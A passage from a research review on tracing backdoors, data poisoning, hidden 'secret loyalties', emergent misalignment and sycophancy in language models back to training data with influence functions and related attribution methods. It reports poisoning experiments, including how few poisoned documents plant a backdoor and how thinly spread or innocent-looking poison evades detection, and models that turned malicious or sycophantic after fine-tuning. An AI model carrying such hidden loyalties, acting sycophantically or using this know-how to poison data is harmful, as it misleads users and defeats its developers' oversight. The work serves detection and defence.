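Combining six kinds of rewording worked much better. On 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of them poisoned, one version of the method flagged 30 examples, all of them poisoned. Another flagged 50, including all 33 poisoned ones. These precisions of 100% and 66% aren't directly comparable with the earlier 3.5%, although Li presents them as an improvement on it, because the 3.5% (23 poisoned examples among 653 flagged) came from the larger dataset. The attack was also weak. Over 32 test tasks, it raised the share of positive answers only from 62% to 64%, although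 the effect was larger on some tasks.

In a second experiment, Li poisoned 1% of a set of grade-school math problems, about 75 examples, so that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B would answer with a fixed sentence whenever the name appeared. Six of the ten top-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model stopped producing the sentence, even though about 60 poisoned examples remained. The 15 may have been the ones that mattered, or the attack may have barely worked to begin with. Retraining without 100 random examples instead would help show which. On another model, TinyLlama, 5% of the data was poison, and a simple cutoff found all of it but flagged most of the dataset, for a precision of 5.9%.

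### The 2024 case against influence functions, and what followed

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* tested more directly how well attribution finds planted data. Li, Zhao and their colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of ordinary ones. This made the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. The researchers then used three gradient methods to trace harmful responses back to the data.

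On Llama-2, when half of the data was harmful, the top-ranked example was harmful for 93 to 95% of queries. This fell to 29 to 52% when 25% of the data was harmful, and to between 0.1 and 7% when 8% was. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of the query and the training examples, scored about 98% at all three levels. But it can rank a harmful example first and still miss most of the others. On Mistral, with 8% of the data harmful, it put a harmful example first for 96% of queries, but only 16% of the harmful examples made it into the top 20.

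At the lowest fraction, the gradient methods did worse on Llama-2 than random choice, which would have put a harmful example first 8% of the time. The low-loss penalty, which none of the three methods corrected for, may have pushed harmful examples down the ranking. On Mistral, the same methods beat chance but put a harmful example first for only 10 to 21% of queries.

The paper's broadest objection is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. It reports that fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters equally far, by 0.13, but the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the harmless data and 91% after the harmful data. This shows that the distance parameters move is uninformative about behavior. Influence scores also use direction, through the dot product with the query's gradient, and two equally long moves can have opposite effects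 on a query. MAGIC also closely matches retraining on a two-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the definition of influence is sound and the errors come from the approximations.

The three methods did not include EK-FAC, although Grosse and colleagues had reported that it was competitive with much more compute-intensive ways of handling the Hessian. *DATE-LM* has since tested EK-FAC on a similar task. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. In a harder version, they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests.

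| Method | 1B model | 1B model, look-alikes added | 8B model | 8B model, look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 | did not scale | did not scale |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS, another cosine method | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
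| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

On the 1B model, EK-FAC's better curvature estimate added 0.06 to the plain dot product's score, and dividing by the gradients' lengths added 0.14. So the Hessian seems to matter less than the low-loss penalty for this kind of poison. A random ranking would score below 0.01, far less than these methods. Influence scores therefore clearly carry information about planted data in language models, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the 2024 results.

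Representation similarity isn't always better either. Another of Jiao and colleagues' tests involved finding the documents behind a fact the model had learned. They changed names in the documents to plausible wrong ones, so that matching words would not be enough to find them. On a 1B model, gradient cosine similarity found 49% of the relevant documents in its top 50, and representation similarity found 38%. On the 8B model, both found 63%.

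### Why the results differ

The kind of trigger explains part of the disagreement. With a single trigger phrase, the gradient methods in the 2024 paper ranked a matching poisoned example first for 72 to 82% of queries. With five different phrases, the figure fell to between 16 and 43%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since only examples with the same phrase as the query counted as correct. Gradient methods can also fail with a single trigger. They did little better than chance in the RepT experiment, where the poisoned examples looked much like the clean ones apart from the trigger.

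Attribution can still work when the poison fraction is small, though high precision is harder to reach. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method succeeded at 0.07%, while the 2024 paper's gradient methods did poorly at 8%. Hammoudeh and Lowd normalized the gradients and used checkpoints from throughout training, including some from before the model had learned the poison. A developer who kept those checkpoints would be much better able to trace the poison than one with only the final model.

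Attribution does not consistently get harder as models get larger. In *DATE-LM*, gradient cosine similarity performed worse on the 8B model than on the 1B model, while representation similarity performed much better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a method's performance on small models poorly predicts its performance on large ones.

The choice of query can affect precision as much as the choice of method. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs with 10% poison, Δ-Influence had a precision of 49% for BadNet when it started from one misclassified image and 67% when it started from ten. For EK-FAC, requiring a training example to score high for nearly all of the ten images raised precision from 22% to 49%. These results support building a query from many disloyal responses.

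The choice of query also matters. When *Δ-Influence* traced a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image, the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 survived the removal test completely, though the same substitution worked on CIFAR-100. Two poisoned examples may each help cause a behavior without having much influence on each other. If content inspection turns up a disloyal transcript, an investigator should therefore give its prompt to the model and trace the model's response instead of the transcript.

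### When attribution beats reading the data

Content inspection works better than attribution for finding obvious poison. A person or a language model could spot a math problem whose answer is an irrelevant sentence about a film character, and a search for that sentence would find all the other examples. In *DATE-LM*, the classifier WildGuard lost hardly any accuracy when safe refusals resembling the harmful examples were added, but the attribution methods confused the two. Representation similarity beat WildGuard only on the 8B model, and only without those refusals.

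Safety classifiers have an advantage here because their developers trained them to recognize toxicity. They wouldn't have that advantage against a loyalty, since no ready-made classifier is built to detect bias toward one particular politician. A general-purpose language model can do better, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with Lamerton and Roger's transcripts, but only if the examples look suspicious.

Attribution has the advantage when poisoned data looks normal. The poisoned images in Witches' Brew have correct labels and no obvious flaws, yet Shan and colleagues traced them with a precision above 99%. Two older defenses, which look for outliers in the model's internal representations, reached about 50%. In the facts test, keyword search found 31% of the relevant documents for the 8B model, about half as many as gradient cosine similarity. Those documents made ordinary-looking claims, and their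 wording didn't show which ones the model had learned from.

Reading the training data is also faster and cheaper than attribution when a behavior is easy to describe. It therefore makes sense to read first, then use attribution to look for examples that contributed to the behavior but did not seem suspicious.

### How closely these tests resemble a loyalty

Most of the successes involve a fixed trigger and one wrong answer, and Lamerton and Roger's loyalty has neither. This undermines Li's method in particular, because it relies on a trigger that works regardless of meaning, while a loyalty depends on meaning. If the request would hurt the politician instead of helping, a loyal model should behave differently, and the poisoned examples' scores should change along with those of the other examples. Replacing the principal with a control principal might be a better test, since a loyalty should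 be unusually sensitive to that change.

The harmful fine-tuning data in the 2024 paper is a closer match to a hidden loyalty, because it had no trigger and changed the model's behavior across many topics. The gradient methods also did worst on this test. But harmful instructions are much easier to recognize than a well-disguised loyalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether attribution could find subtle examples.

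*DATE-LM* includes safe look-alikes, and its scoring treats a refusal near the top of the ranking as a mistake. In Lamerton and Roger's dataset, however, refusals are part of the poison, so a method could be right to rank them high. A comparison with content labels would miss this, and only retraining would show it.

The amount of poison is less of an obstacle, since Lamerton and Roger's lowest fraction, 3.125%, is higher than in several of the successful experiments. How much of the poison an investigator has to find matters more. Removing a fifth of the poison defeated Witches' Brew, but the frequency trigger survived unless nearly all of its poison was removed. A loyalty that takes many examples to learn might weaken noticeably when some of them are removed. Lamerton and Roger's diluted datasets can't confirm this, because they contain about as much poison as the original.

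## Whether misalignment that nobody planted can also be traced

In most tests so far, researchers planted the training examples that caused the misbehavior. If attribution can also find the examples behind misbehavior that nobody intended, a convincing ranking of examples is weak evidence of sabotage. People who argue for tracing loyalties often assume that an investigator can find a cause in the data only if someone planted it, which would make a successful search evidence of sabotage.

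### What the claim compares

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* contrasts planted misalignment with a wide class of accidents, such as a drive for self-preservation developed during reinforcement learning. The essay argues that these arise from the dynamics of training, without outside tampering. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a narrower comparison with emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Researchers first described it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice and argue that AIs should enslave humans.

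The two comparisons are easy to confuse, partly because some authors call any unplanned misalignment "emergent". Emergent misalignment in the narrow sense comes from training on a particular dataset, and a model that never trains on that dataset doesn't develop the misbehavior. A drive for self-preservation may not come from any particular dataset. Emergent misalignment is therefore an easy case for attribution, and tracing it successfully doesn't show that attribution would work on other unplanned misalignment.

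In the essay, "trail" mostly means evidence of tampering, such as access logs. An accident leaves no such evidence, but it may still have a cause in the training data.

### Some bad advice does more damage than other bad advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Over 95% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were acceptable before fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterward. Removing a random 20% of the examples and retraining barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs with different random seeds and data orders, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

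Every example in the dataset was bad, and a random 5% of them (about 300) was enough to produce the full effect. Removing a fifth of the dataset was therefore very unlikely to eliminate the misalignment, however good the ranking was, so the drop of only five points doesn't show that the ranking was poor.

In a clearer test of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each. The top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random group of the same size, and the bottom group about 20 points less. In between, misalignment mostly fell with the score. Even the low-scoring examples caused some misalignment, so the data didn't divide into harmful and harmless examples.

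Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with those of WildGuard, the safety classifier that did well in *DATE-LM*. This comparison tests whether an investigator could have found the same examples by reading them. Removing the fifth of the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. They then trained a model on half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Removing WildGuard's top fifth took out more of the bad advice, but removing EK-FAC's top fifth left the model slightly less misaligned, so EK-FAC was better at picking out the bad advice that did the most damage.

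This result seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's test on reckless financial advice, where removing the examples chosen by a language-model judge eliminated the misalignment, while removing those chosen by EK-FAC hardly beat random removal. The number of examples removed may explain the difference. Rosser and Lee removed 6,000 examples from a dataset with exactly 6,000 bad ones, so a method that recognized bad advice could remove nearly all of it. Paulo and colleagues removed only a fifth of the data, so it mattered which bad examples they chose. A good classifier is therefore the better choice when an investigator can discard everything suspicious, while influence scores are more useful for finding the worst of many suspicious examples.

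Nobody knows why some of the bad advice causes more misalignment than the rest. One of the examples with the highest influence scores told a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been an undercover intelligence agent. One of the lowest-scoring recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and several other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment less than selecting it by influence score. Part of the effect may be that the model learns less from some examples. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced how often the model gave bad career advice, from about 95% of the time to just under 80%.

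The ranking also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds, the influence scores from those runs had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model usually still helped with filtering, but less than the model's own scores did, so an investigator should compute the scores on the suspected model itself. The disagreement between models also suggests that part of the cause is what each model had learned before fine-tuning.

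### Tracing harmful answers to insecure code

Insecure code is a harder test than bad career advice because, unlike the career advice, it does not resemble the harmful advice it leads to. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to programming, and computed gradients for those answers and for 12,000 coding examples, half insecure and half secure. They scored each coding example by its average gradient similarity to the harmful answers.

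The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients on the models before any training on insecure code, the AUCs were 0.431 and 0.552. The link between the code and the harmful answers therefore appeared mostly after fine-tuning, as expected if the code caused the misbehavior. However, they didn't retrain either model without the top-ranked code, so they showed that the gradients align but not that the highest-scoring examples did the most harm.

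Using one model's gradients to trace another model's answers gave inconsistent results. The Mistral model's gradients worked almost as well on Qwen's harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.832. The Qwen model's gradients gave an AUC of only 0.247 on Mistral's answers, meaning secure code outscored insecure code about three times out of four. An investigator who had only that ranking would have suspected the secure half of the data.

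Reddy and colleagues did retrain models in a second experiment, which examined an accidental problem closer to what developers face. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model easier to trick into harmful answers, even when none of the examples looks harmful. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by gradient similarity to a collection of unsafe responses. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the rest SafeTulu. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds computer-optimized text to a harmful request.

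| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model, mostly without loss of ability. It also did best against a second attack that spreads the harmful request over a conversation. All the gradients came from a small Qwen model, so this ranking carried over to other models, unlike the one for insecure code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of safety depends less on the particular model than the link between code and harmful answers does.

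However, the removal of an example does not show that it caused the misalignment. The filter took out about 40% of the examples in two subsets that teach models how to handle harmful requests, including a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. The query consisted of unsafe responses, so the method may have given high scores to anything on the same subjects. Reddy and colleagues also found that the removed data more often included failed attempts to run code and simple arithmetic told as a story, but they present this only as a pattern worth testing. When they removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B 39% of the time, slightly more often than with no filtering, probably because the filter was now removing examples that had been keeping the model safe.

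### Causes that go back to pretraining

If the bad advice that matters most differs between models, pretraining may be part of the reason. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice in the same fields. They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify features that were more active after training on the harmful advice. Many of these features correspond to a kind of character or tone, such as a manipulator or a mocking voice.

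Some of these features could cause misalignment even without training on harmful advice. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature normally responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. When Vetter and colleagues artificially increased its activation in a version of the model that had not been trained on harmful advice, 62% of responses were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on such advice. The model evidently already had this character, and fine-tuning brought it out.

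To find where such characters come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. Descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces ranked near the top. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The companies behind the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the documents came from a different collection. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

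Fine-tuning on the top documents did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of the Gemma model's answers were misaligned, and far fewer were incoherent. With questions and answers based on random documents, the misalignment rate reached 4.0%. So both the subject matter and the form or wording of the examples contributed. One explanation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role, and that examples written by a language model do this efficiently.

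Testing whether the documents created the character would require changing the pretraining data. In a related experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI, and found that discussion of AI contributed to misalignment. This is causal evidence that pretraining text can shape a model's later behavior, though it concerns writing about AI, not Vetter and colleagues' villains. It also suggests that misalignment can come from the work of many writers, such as novelists and journalists, who never meant to affect a model.

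### Ordinary behaviors that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee's other experiment is the strongest evidence that some unplanned behaviors can't be traced to a set of examples. For six of the seven behaviors they tested in OLMo 3, filtering generally did no better than removing data at random, and this was still broadly true when they removed 25% of the data instead of 10%.

The methods failed even on some behaviors that look easy to find in the training data. One was telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples (roughly 50 of 25,000) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 examples that each method chose did not make the model say it less. Another was using bold type. When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, the retrained model used bold in just as many answers.

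They suspected that fine-tuning had only brought out behaviors the model already had. To test this, they took responses from the fully trained OLMo 3, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. The continuations showed that this earlier model already had most of the behaviors. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seemed to have taught.

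Refusal was also the behavior that filtering could remove. It did not increase when Rosser and Lee trained a model only on coding problems, but it returned when they added the quarter of the data that their methods had linked most strongly to refusal. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because the model seemed to learn it in fine-tuning but kept it after filtering.

The cause may have been in data that Rosser and Lee didn't search. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through mid-training, an extra training stage on selected text that already includes Tulu 3 and other examples of how an assistant behaves. When they started from a version of the model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. So the negative result is partly due to searching the wrong stage. It also comes from a small-scale imitation of the real fine-tuning process, which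 used 1% of the data and produced a model that gave a usable answer only about half the time.

### Sycophancy spread across preference data

Researchers studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, searched the dataset that produced it and still found no examples to blame. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training with DPO.

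Nothing in the preference data openly taught this, and a reader who checked the pairs for sycophancy would have concluded that they discouraged it. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction from the user, and in those the user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed. The accepted responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was the accepted one in just 10.6% of cases.

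Blank and colleagues then applied the activation method that had cut harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 63%. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. This is weak evidence that the cause was diffuse, because training on about 75,000 pairs drawn at random from one part of the dataset produced the full effect. Over 70% of the data could be removed without making a difference, so removing the highest-ranked pairs might have had no effect even if the ranking was good. A second method gave stronger evidence. It selected the 25,000 pairs it predicted would make the model most sycophantic, but training on them made the model little or no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

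Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy instead to the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half the dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every accepted response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written every rejected response. DPO rewards a model for making accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. If one model C writes all the accepted responses and another model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is

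ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the response. Training on this reward pushes the student toward anything that C is more likely to write than R. That can include habits that never appear in the dataset, such as giving in to a user who pushes back.

If this account is right, the student's sycophancy should rise with ln(s_C/s_R), the logarithm of the ratio of C's sycophancy rate to R's. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so the value is 3.1 with the original labels and −3.1 with the labels swapped. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Across 15 students that learned from different pairs of models, the formula accounted for 76% of the variation.

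This causal result is as clear as any from a removal test on planted poison. Blank and colleagues got it by changing the source of the responses. Both of their attempts to pick out individual pairs failed, so an investigator who looked only at single examples would have found nothing.

Even the stage of training responsible is open to dispute. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test where the user disputes answers about mathematics and medicine, OLMo 3's sycophancy rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, far less than the increase from 12% to 32% that Blank and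 colleagues reported.

The two groups used different questions and different kinds of pressure, so both may be right about what they measured. Both found that preference training slightly reduced sycophancy under pushback in another model, Tülu 3, whose responses came from a wider mix of models. But an investigator who built a query from Yang and colleagues' test would be directed to earlier data than one who used Blank and colleagues' test, even though both tests are meant to measure the same fault in the same model.

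Human preferences may also weakly encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. In that case, thousands of correct labels would each contribute a little to the model's sycophancy, and a developer would have no reason to remove any one of them.

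### Causes without an author

Misalignment that nobody planted can also have a traceable cause. Removing all the reckless financial advice eliminated the emergent misalignment in Rosser and Lee's test, and swapping the labels nearly eliminated the sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' test. At an ordinary company, someone would have bought the financial dataset or chosen the two Qwen models without intending the result. Reddy and colleagues compare emergent misalignment to a type of poisoning in which every example looks legitimate, but stress that the two have similar effects and different origins.

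The pattern of influence scores can help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't establish that someone acted on purpose. The causes of accidental misalignment often vary in strength or are spread over much of the data, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the target of an attack has unusually many strong influences in the training data. But the effects of planted poison can also be uneven. In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the poisoned images apparently accounted for all of the attack's effect. And if a developer innocently bought one bad dataset, the cause would be concentrated even though there was no attacker.

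The distinction matters most for a loyalty that arises by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates a motivation's origin from its content, because an attacker could implant an ideology and an accident could produce a loyalty. Grok's deference to Elon Musk may be an accidental loyalty. According to Forethought, xAI acknowledged that the behavior was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

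According to the essay, if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be easier to pass off as accidents. By its account, a loyalty is less suspicious the more prominent its principal is in the training data, and more suspicious if it seems designed to escape notice. Attribution could help with that judgment by showing whether the behavior depends on a small batch of unusual examples or on thousands of news articles about a famous person.

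### Which kind of cause a broad loyalty would have

Lamerton and Roger describe a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors to broad loyalties. Most attribution tests with planted poison are at the backdoor end. Nobody has run one on a broad loyalty, so how it would likely behave in such a test has to be inferred from the other cases.

A hidden loyalty, like a planted trigger, should depend on specific training examples. Training on coding problems brought out many of an assistant's ordinary habits because the model already had them, but there is no reason to expect such training to make a model loyal to a particular foreign minister. That would take examples connecting the model's conduct to the minister. Removing all of those examples should prevent the loyalty, just as removing all the financial advice prevented the misalignment.

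Within the poisoned set, a broad loyalty would probably look more like emergent misalignment. A model learns about devoted servants and discreet agents in pretraining, just as it learns about villains. If Vetter and colleagues are right that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant, the poison might only have to attach one of these characters and give it a principal to serve. Many of the poisoned examples would then be interchangeable. A small share might be enough, as 5% of the bad career advice was, so an investigator could remove most of the poison, retrain the model and still see the loyalty. The examples that mattered most would also differ between models.

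Both considerations favor tracing a broad loyalty to whole batches of data, such as everything from one contributor, vendor or date. An investigator could add up the influence scores for each batch and run the removal test on entire batches. This avoids the need to find each poisoned example, and the batches correspond to the records that would identify a person. The approach works less well if the attacker's examples are scattered among everyone else's. Different methods can also point to different sources, as they did with the OLMo 2 preference data.

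Rosser and Lee's experiment with coding problems also suggests a way to check whether a loyalty arose by accident. The developer can take a copy of the model from before the suspected stage and train it on unrelated data. If the copy develops the same favoritism, the suspected examples weren't necessary, and the investigator should look at earlier stages or consider that nobody planted the loyalty. This check is most important when the model seems loyal to its developer or the developer's chief executive, because almost any training that teaches a model to act as a company's assistant might bring out some deference to the people who run that company.

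## Poison that is spread thinly or looks innocent

Testing whole batches of data is most useful when no single example has much effect, as when an attacker spreads the poison across hundreds of examples. Poisoned examples may also look unrelated to the behavior they cause, or do nothing until the developer mixes them with other data. A real attack could combine all of these problems, but they require different remedies.

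### Many examples with small effects

The earlier example of a model that predicts the mean of its training targets can show how a group test succeeds where a ranking fails. Suppose there are now 1,000 targets, of which an attacker set 250 to 4 and the other 750 are 0. The model predicts 1, but without the poison it would predict 0.

The influence formula predicts that removing a single 4 would change the answer by −0.003 and removing a single 0 would change it by +0.001. Both predictions are almost exactly right. In practice, random projection and approximate curvature add an error to every score. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, they are more than three times as large as the effect of a 4. A randomly chosen 4 would then look more suspicious than a randomly chosen 0 only 61% of the time. The 250 most suspicious targets would include about 88 of the 4s, compared with about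 63 in a random selection.

If the errors are independent, averaging over 250 scores shrinks this error by a factor of √250, to about 0.0006, while the average score of the 4s stays at −0.003. An investigator who compared the 4s as a group with random groups of the same size, whose scores average about zero, would see a clear difference. Removing one 4 and retraining moves the answer by 0.003, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide, but removing all 250 lowers it to 0.

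Averaging only works if the errors are independent. Suppose one contributor writes in an unusual style, and the method's scores for everything in that style are off by 0.003 in the same direction. Averaging would not remove that error, and an innocent contributor would look as guilty as the attacker. A removal test on the contributor's whole batch would correct the mistake because it doesn't rely on the scores.

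### Choosing the group without using the scores

The investigator also has to pick the group without using the scores. Even if no target had any influence, the 250 lowest of 1,000 random scores would average −0.013, about four times the true average for the poison. A group chosen for its low scores will therefore always look poisoned when judged by those same scores.

Grouping the data by the developer's records, such as by which contributor or model wrote it, avoids this problem. It works less well when more clean data shares a group with the poison. If one contributor supplied all the 4s and nothing else, that contributor's average score is −0.003, nearly five times the random error. If the same person also supplied 250 of the 0s, the average is −0.001, about twice the random error. If every contributor's data contains the same share of 4s, comparing contributors does not help locate the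 poison.

Averaging helps much less with small groups. A contributor who supplied 50 of the 4s would stand out by only about twice the random error. Among 20 contributors whose data had no effect, at least one would stand out that far in the same direction by chance almost 30% of the time. It therefore makes sense to test a few large groups first and then divide the suspicious ones.

Without useful records, an investigator can cluster the examples by their text or their gradients. Clustering by text will isolate the poison only if the poisoned examples read alike. Clustering by gradient could group examples that read differently but change the model in similar ways. Shan and colleagues' method grouped poisoned images by their effect on the model in this way.

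### How accurate group estimates are

Adding up individual scores understates the effect of removing the 4s by a quarter, as in the four-target example. Errors like this matter less if the method still ranks the groups correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the rankings on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, containing from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect. The rank correlations were 0.89 to 0.99, even though most predictions were too small.

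They also grouped a language dataset by the crowdworker who wrote each example, much as an investigator would. The predicted effects of removing each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, so the most prolific contributor isn't necessarily the best place to start.

These results come from linear models, and even for those, Koh and colleagues constructed groups whose predicted effect had the wrong sign. Their analysis also suggests that the sum understates a group's effect most when little of the remaining data pushes the model in the same direction. This may well be true of poison, since hardly anything else in a training set would teach a model to serve a particular principal. The sum could therefore understate the poison's effect more than that of any other group.

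Dividing by the curvature of only the remaining data removes the error in the 1,000-target example. Koh and colleagues found this correction accurate on most of their datasets. However, it requires a new inverse Hessian for every group, which would take a great deal of computation for a language model.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, propose a different correction that adds a term for each pair of examples in the group. The term is large when two examples move the model in similar ways and the query curves in that direction. On groups of similar examples, the correction raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. It makes no difference in the 1,000-target example, because the query there is a straight-line function of the parameter. The largest model tested was a small image classifier, and the researchers did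 not try the correction on poison. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a model to estimate a group's influence instead of simply adding up the influences of its examples.

### When the number of examples matters and when the fraction does

How many poisoned documents an investigator has to find depends on what the poison does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the backdoor experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models of four sizes on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the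 largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In another of their experiments, later training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, so a fixed number of examples doesn't guarantee a lasting effect.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a behavior that needed no trigger. Their poison gave models a liking for a chosen person, country or religion. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the poison made no difference while the poisoned fraction stayed at 40%.

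A reader's comment on the researchers' follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, offers an explanation. Clean data never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does nothing to discourage the triggered behavior, whereas every clean example works against a change that affects all of a model's answers.

The mean-predicting model shows how both results can hold. With one parameter, its prediction depends only on the fraction of targets that are 4s rather than 0s. If there are 250 4s, it predicts 1 when there are 1,000 targets in total and 0.01 when there are 100,000. If we add a second parameter that the model uses only when a trigger is present, and the trigger accompanies every 4 and no 0, the model can fit every target by predicting 4 with the trigger and 0 without it, however many 0s we add.

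If this account is right, a loyalty that influences every conversation would require poisoning a substantial share of the data, which would make it easier to find by comparing batches. A loyalty limited to rare situations might need far less. The loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger studied did not clearly weaken when they diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations. If a few hundred poisoned documents came from a website that supplied millions, they would barely change the site's average score. An investigator would need to compare smaller groups of documents, such as one account's uploads in one week.

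### Training data that does not show the behavior

A training example can teach a behavior without showing any sign of it, so content inspection can miss poisoned data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this effect, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on those lists. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12% to over 60%.

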